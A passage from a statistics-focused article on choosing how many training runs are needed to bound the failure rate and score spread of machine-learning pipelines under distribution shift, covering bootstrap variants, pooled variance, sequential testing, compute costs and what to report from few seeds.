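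The *parametric* bootstrap fits a distribution to the scores and draws new samples from it. With a normal distribution fitted to the example, 95% of the resampled estimates of the 5th percentile lie above about 55%, which gives 55% as the lower bound. If the scores really are normal, a bound calculated this way from five runs holds in only about 82% of samples, because the procedure treats *s* as the true σ. The tolerance factor in the previous section also assumes normal scores, but its bound of 45.9% comes from a method that does hold 95% of the time, so the parametric bootstrap has no advantage here. It is more useful for distributions that have no published tables.

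The *m out of n* bootstrap draws *m* scores per resample, far fewer than *n*, which fixes the ordinary bootstrap's theoretical failure for extremes. With 100 runs, only 10% of resamples of ten contain the worst run, compared with 63% of resamples of 100. The minimum of a small resample then relates to the 100 runs as the observed minimum relates to the whole run distribution. But *m* must be large and also a small fraction of *n*. The method also has to rescale its results from size *m* to size *n*, and the right scaling depends on the shape of the tail. With five runs, a team could draw two or three scores at a time, which is neither a large number nor a small fraction of five.

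### Pooling many tasks

Benchmarks in reinforcement learning often include dozens of tasks with a few runs each. For such benchmarks, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed a *stratified bootstrap* in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. It resamples each task's runs separately, with replacement, drawing as many runs as the task has. It then computes one aggregate score from the resampled runs of all tasks. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval for the aggregate score on this fixed set of tasks.

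Agarwal and colleagues tested the bootstrap on 26 Atari video games. They trained one algorithm 200 times on each game and treated those runs as the true distribution of scores. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and checked how often the bootstrap interval contained the true value. For the mean score on a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and for many games it still fell short at 30. For aggregate scores across all 26 games, five to ten runs per game were enough, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow. The percentile method did better than BCa with so few runs.

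Pooling helps because the errors of the different tasks partly cancel and because the spread of the aggregate is estimated from all the runs together. With 26 tasks and three runs each, the data offer 26 × 2 = 52 degrees of freedom for the spread, where a single task offers two. But Hesterberg points out that the narrowness of the bootstrap depends on the number of runs *within* each group, so adding tasks doesn't remove it. For normal scores, a simple mean across tasks and the percentile method, the approximate coverage is:

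| Runs per task | One task | Mean over many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

The last column shows the limit as the number of tasks grows. It agrees with what Agarwal and colleagues observed, including the shortfall at three runs.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean or median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores. It gives narrower intervals than the median and resists outliers, but that resistance is a drawback when the question is about bad runs. If one run in ten collapses on every task, most of the collapsed runs fall in the discarded lowest quarter. The score distributions they propose, which plot the share of all runs above each possible score, still show the low runs.

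Even the full pooled distribution can't bound the tail of a single task. Suppose a pipeline is trained five times on each of 26 tasks and all 130 runs pass. With 95% confidence, the failure rate *averaged over the tasks* is at most 2.3%. But the five passing runs on any one task only show, at the same confidence, that its failure rate is at most 45%. If one task failed that often and the others never did, the average would be only 1.7%, which is within the pooled bound. Applying the pooled bound to one task requires assuming that the tasks fail about equally often, and the Atari data give little reason to expect that. Across 100 runs per game, some games had skewed scores, others heavy tails, and others several peaks.

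The stratified bootstrap also assumes that scores on different tasks come from separate training runs, as they did for the Atari games, where each agent learned one game. Robustness studies usually train one model and test it on many shifts, such as blur, pixelation and altered contrast. A model that does poorly on one may do poorly on the others. Resampling each shifted test separately would ignore this correlation and could make the interval for the average too narrow. The team should instead resample whole models with all their scores. It then has five independent runs, however many shifted tests it adds.

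## Choosing the number of runs

How many runs a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. The team should settle both before it trains anything, in this order:

1. Name the claim. It can concern the average, the spread, a low percentile or the failure rate.
2. Fix the pipeline, the shifted test and the sources of randomness that each new seed will change.
3. For a claim about bad runs, choose the bar, the *tolerance* (the highest failure rate the team will accept) and the confidence level.
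4. Look up the number of runs and make exactly that many.
5. Count every run, including any that crashed or looked wrong.

The order matters because a team that has already seen the scores can usually find a bar that its runs clear.

No number of runs can show that a pipeline never fails, so someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Choi and colleagues suggest tolerating a failure rate of up to 10%, at 90% confidence, for an internal prototype, and up to 1%, at 99% confidence, for a model that screens clinical text. The first standard requires at least 22 runs and the second at least 459.

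The table gives the number of runs needed for the main claims. The first row assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the last three rows use 95% confidence.

| Claim | Fewest runs | Runs in a less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Scores vary more on the shifted test than on the ordinary one | 5, if the true spread is four times as large | 15, if it is twice as large |
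| σ, with a typical error of 20% | 14, if scores are normal | 32, if the excess kurtosis is 3 |
| σ, with a typical error of 10% | 51, if scores are normal | 126, if the excess kurtosis is 3 |
| At most 10% of runs fail (10th percentile) | 29, if no run fails | 61, if up to two fail |
| At most 5% of runs fail (5th percentile) | 59, if no run fails | 124, if up to two fail |
| At most 1% of runs fail (1st percentile) | 299, if no run fails | 628, if up to two fail |

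### Why the minimum is often too few

The minimum number of runs supports a failure-rate claim only if none of them fails, and even a good pipeline can fail occasionally. For a 5% tolerance the minimum is 59 runs, and a pipeline with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing them all without a failure. A test with 124 runs allows up to two failures, which raises that pipeline's chance of passing to 87%.

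The closer the true failure rate is to the tolerance, the more runs it takes to tell them apart. The next table shows the chance that a pipeline passes at a 10% tolerance and 90% confidence. The figures for 22 and 59 runs are from Choi and colleagues, and the last row is from the binomial formula.

| Runs | Failures allowed | True failure rate 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 80% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
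| 59 | 2 | 98% | 74% | 43% | 6% |
| 128 | 8 | over 99% | 98% | 81% | 10% |

A pipeline with a true failure rate of 5% is well within the 10% tolerance, but a test of 59 runs would approve it less than half the time. In 59 runs, it fails about three times on average and a pipeline at the 10% limit fails about six times, and chance often hides a difference that small. The 5% pipeline needs 128 runs for an 80% chance of passing.

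### Pilot runs and claims about the average

The number of runs for a claim about the average depends on σ. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive it for the claim that two pipelines have the same average to within a chosen margin. If the averages really are equal, an 80% chance of establishing this at the 5% level takes roughly

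*n* = 17 × (σ / margin)²

runs of each pipeline. With the σ of 6.26 points from the five-run example and a margin of 2 points, that is about 170 runs each. A margin of 5 points takes about 27.

Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to an earlier comparison of two methods for training a model to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. With two runs per method, the average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the data were not enough to show that the methods were equal to within 0.01. Given the spread across those runs, the comparison had about a 3% chance of showing this and would have needed 12 runs per method.

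A team that doesn't know σ can do four to six pilot runs and put the resulting *s* into the formula, but this often gives too few runs. Knopov and Shvai tested the procedure on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They drew five pilot runs for each of two methods, computed the number of runs needed and drew that many new ones. About two thirds of the pilots gave too few runs, because a sample *s* falls below σ more often than above it, and the procedure reached a 66% chance of success instead of the target of 80%. The ten pilot runs also included none of the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time.

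Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the variance instead of *s*² raised the success rate to 80% and the average total, including the pilot, from 34 runs to 50. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, since reusing them would make the number of runs depend on the data.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of ten seeds and notes that reviewers often ask authors how many seeds they ran and why. Such a pilot is too small for planning a claim about the failure rate, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The team must instead assume a true failure rate and accept that the pipeline may not pass if the assumption is too optimistic.

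### Adding runs and adding tests

If a team responds to a failed test by training more copies and testing again, each new test is another chance to approve a bad pipeline by luck. Suppose a pipeline fails 10% of the time and the team trains batches of 22 until one batch has no failures. Each batch has a 9.8% chance of having no failures, so the team approves the pipeline within five batches about 40% of the time, even though a single batch without failures seems to give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

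The remedy is to divide the allowed error among the planned verdicts before the first run. Two verdicts at 95% confidence have a combined error of at most 10%. For a tolerated failure rate of 10%, a team could approve after 29 runs if none failed, and otherwise continue to 61 runs and approve if at most two failed. The 61 runs can include the first 29, because the combined error can't exceed the sum of the two errors even when the verdicts share data. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 2% would have a 56% chance of approval after 29 runs and at least an 88% chance by 61 runs.

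A team needs more runs when it evaluates on several shifted tests. If it uses its worst run to bound the 5th percentile on each of ten tests, at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50%. To guarantee 95% joint confidence, the team needs 99.5% confidence on each test, which raises the number of runs from 59 to 104. It can evaluate the same 104 models on all ten tests, so training compute rises by about three quarters.

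If the team has set a threshold for every test in advance, it can avoid the extra runs by counting a run as failed when it misses any of the ten thresholds. If 59 runs then produce no failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs meet all ten. This standard is harder to meet, since a pipeline that fails each test in 1% of runs could fail at least one test in up to 10% of runs. Choi and colleagues propose the same method for models that must work for several groups of people.

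### What the runs cost

For small fine-tuning jobs, dozens of runs are cheap. Choi and colleagues give the training and evaluation time on the graphics processors they used.

| Runs | BERT-base (110 million parameters) | Qwen3-14B (14.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 22 | 2.6 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 59 | 6.9 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 459 | 54 minutes | 20 hours |

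Running all 36 of their pipelines 59 times each took about 30 GPU-hours. They also point out that developers already use similar amounts of compute to find good settings. BERT's developers recommend trying 18 combinations of settings for each task, so 22 runs of the chosen combination would roughly double the compute.

These jobs were short, with 120 training steps for BERT-base. Training from scratch takes far more compute, and researchers do fewer runs as models grow. For one set of models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds per size up to 64 million parameters, but one to three at 163 and 431 million. So few runs can't support any of the failure-rate claims in the table.

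### When retraining is expensive

Pooling the standard deviations of similar pipelines can save runs. Twelve pipelines with five runs each have 12 × 4 = 48 degrees of freedom. If they share the same σ, the 95% confidence interval for σ is 0.83 to 1.25 times the pooled *s*, instead of 0.60 to 2.87 times the *s* of a single pipeline. The tolerance factor for covering 95% of runs at 95% confidence falls from 4.20 to about 2.5. With a pooled *s* of 6.26 points, the lower bound in the five-run example would rise from 45.9% to about 56.5%. This bound still assumes that scores are normal.

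*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools variance estimates this way across 16 versions of a small language model. One version has five runs and the other 15 have two each, which gives 4 + 15 = 19 degrees of freedom. The paper warns that two seeds per version can't show that the variances are equal, and reports the results of both seeds.

Evidence from other studies suggests that pipelines often differ in spread, which violates the assumption behind pooling. *Nanopath* (2026), a benchmark for models that read microscope images of tissue, pools the standard deviations of two pipelines with three seeds each, 0.0023 and 0.0004, to get 0.0017. It then treats a gain of 0.004 as reliable. If the estimate of 0.0023 for the more variable pipeline is right, two single runs of that pipeline would differ by at least 0.004 about 23% of the time by chance. Knopov and Shvai found even larger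 differences in spread when they applied the same training recipe to different language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 on another. Pooling is therefore safest for close variants of one pipeline on the same shifted test. It also does not tighten the bound on a failure rate.

Another way to save compute is to rerun only the last stage of training, for example by fine-tuning one pretrained model many times. This works only if future models will start from the same pretrained model, as when a hospital fine-tunes the same published model every month, or if pretraining seeds add little variation. If a company pretrains a new model for each release, repeatedly fine-tuning one of them may miss most of the variation, as it did for the small networks trained on city locations.

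Knopov and Shvai fixed the fine-tuning seed and varied only the pretraining seed, using the 25 separately pretrained BERT models of Sellam and colleagues. The variance of accuracy stayed within 20% of its full value on three tasks. A team with many pretrained models can therefore fine-tune each one only once, but the result doesn't support using a single pretrained model.

Some teams can train only a smaller model many times, so they have to assume that it fails about as often as the large one. The results of Choi and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. With 500 training examples and a bar of 70%, BERT-base failed in none of 59 runs and BERT-large in 11. RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern, with 46 failures for the base version and 13 for the large one. In both cases, the small model's failure rate would have been a poor guide to the large model's. Runs of a small model can still show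 whether a shifted test reveals differences between seeds at all.

### If only one model will be deployed

A team that will deploy a single model and leave it unchanged doesn't need to know about the other runs if it has labelled data from the place where the model will be used. It can test the model on those data and train another if the result is poor. A few hundred labelled examples may cost much less than 59 training runs, and the test measures the model that will be deployed. Choi and colleagues agree that counting failed runs doesn't replace this check.

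The objection is weaker when the model is retrained. Some companies fine-tune a model for every customer, and a hospital network may train the same pipeline separately at each site or retrain it whenever new records arrive. A pipeline that fails one time in five passes a single check 80% of the time, so one good model is weak evidence that the next one will be good. Automated systems may also deploy retrained models without checking each one.

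The failure rate also affects how many runs to plan for. A pipeline that fails with probability β needs 1/(1 − β) runs on average to produce one model that passes. For the RoBERTa-large pipeline that failed in 12 of 59 runs, that is about 1.26. Roughly one time in five a team would need a second run, and one time in 25 a third, which many teams could accept. Failures are more dangerous at sites without labelled data, because nobody there can tell a failed model from a good one. The main protection at such sites is a low failure rate, measured beforehand on a similar shift.

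Regulators already deal with models that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for retraining a medical device in advance, with fixed criteria that each new version must meet. From December 2027 at the earliest, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect. Choi and colleagues argue that for a retrained system this figure should describe the pipeline, because a figure for one model doesn't describe its successor. Neither set of rules explicitly requires a failure rate.

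### Retraining on new data

A failure rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Choi and colleagues took four pipelines that detect made-up answers to questions and retrained them, 29 times for each task, to detect made-up statements in dialogues and summaries. They kept the same optimizer settings and the same 70% threshold.

| Model | Failures, question answering | Failures, dialogue | Failures, summaries |
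|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

BERT-base had passed with an upper bound of 3.8% on its failure rate, but it then failed in 69% of its runs on dialogues. The median run scored 68%, just below the passing score. The new runs had 75 training steps instead of the original 120, which may account for some of the failures. Either way, a user who copied the settings and relied on the published bound would have been misled. New training data make a new pipeline, so a hospital that trains on its own records also has to count failures on those records.

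### How many runs benchmarks ask for

Benchmarks for shifted data mostly require three runs. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of such benchmarks, requires three random seeds on most of its datasets and ten on Camelyon17, where a model has to find cancer in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The standard deviation of accuracy on that hospital's images was 6.4 points across ten seeds with identical settings. Some runs did well on both the training hospitals and the new one, but the training and validation data were not enough to identify those runs reliably.

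With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the 95% interval for the average extends 15.9 points either way with three runs and 4.6 points with ten. Even with ten runs each, two methods have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be significant. More seeds also don't remove the differences between pipelines. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many models on Camelyon17, and those with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital. The variation between models remained high after averaging ten runs of each.

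In ecology and remote sensing, MillionTrees' *Submissions* page follows the WILDS format and requires at least three seeds. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* (2026) uses five seeds for predicting how fires spread. It describes most of its checks as stable across seeds, but in one check, the choice between two scoring methods changed the outcome in two of the five seeds.

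*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) trains three leukaemia-detection networks with three seeds each and tests them on external data. It reports the main scores as a mean and standard deviation across the seeds, but uses only one seed for its significance tests between models. Those tests compare individual trained models, so they can't show that one training method is better than another.

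### What to publish from five runs

A paper with five runs should print all five scores. They take up one line, and readers can use them to compute the standard deviation, count failures against their own threshold or combine them with other runs. Choi and colleagues note that listing runs a team has already done requires no further training. Two of the model descriptions they surveyed stated that the released model was the best of three seeds but gave only the best score.

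A paper should include discarded runs in the number it reports and explain why they were discarded. If it also gives a standard deviation, it should state whether the calculation divides by *n* or *n* − 1. It should also report the size of the shifted test set so that readers can estimate the test noise.

The paper should also list what varied between runs, because the seed number alone doesn't help much. Choi and colleagues drew 198 model descriptions at random. Of these, 110 gave a fixed seed, and in 92 of those it was 42, usually because the training software fills in that value. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) is a better example. It lists its ten seeds and states that each one controls the split between training and validation data, the initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout and the randomness in data loading. It adds that some operations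 on graphics processors may still differ between machines.

For the invented example, a sufficient report could read: "We trained five models with fresh seeds, which set the initial weights, data order and dropout. All five used the same training data and pretrained model, and we discarded no runs. Accuracy on the 287 shifted images was 62%, 71%, 74%, 76% and 78%." The authors could add that, with 95% confidence, at least 55% of such runs will score 62% or higher.
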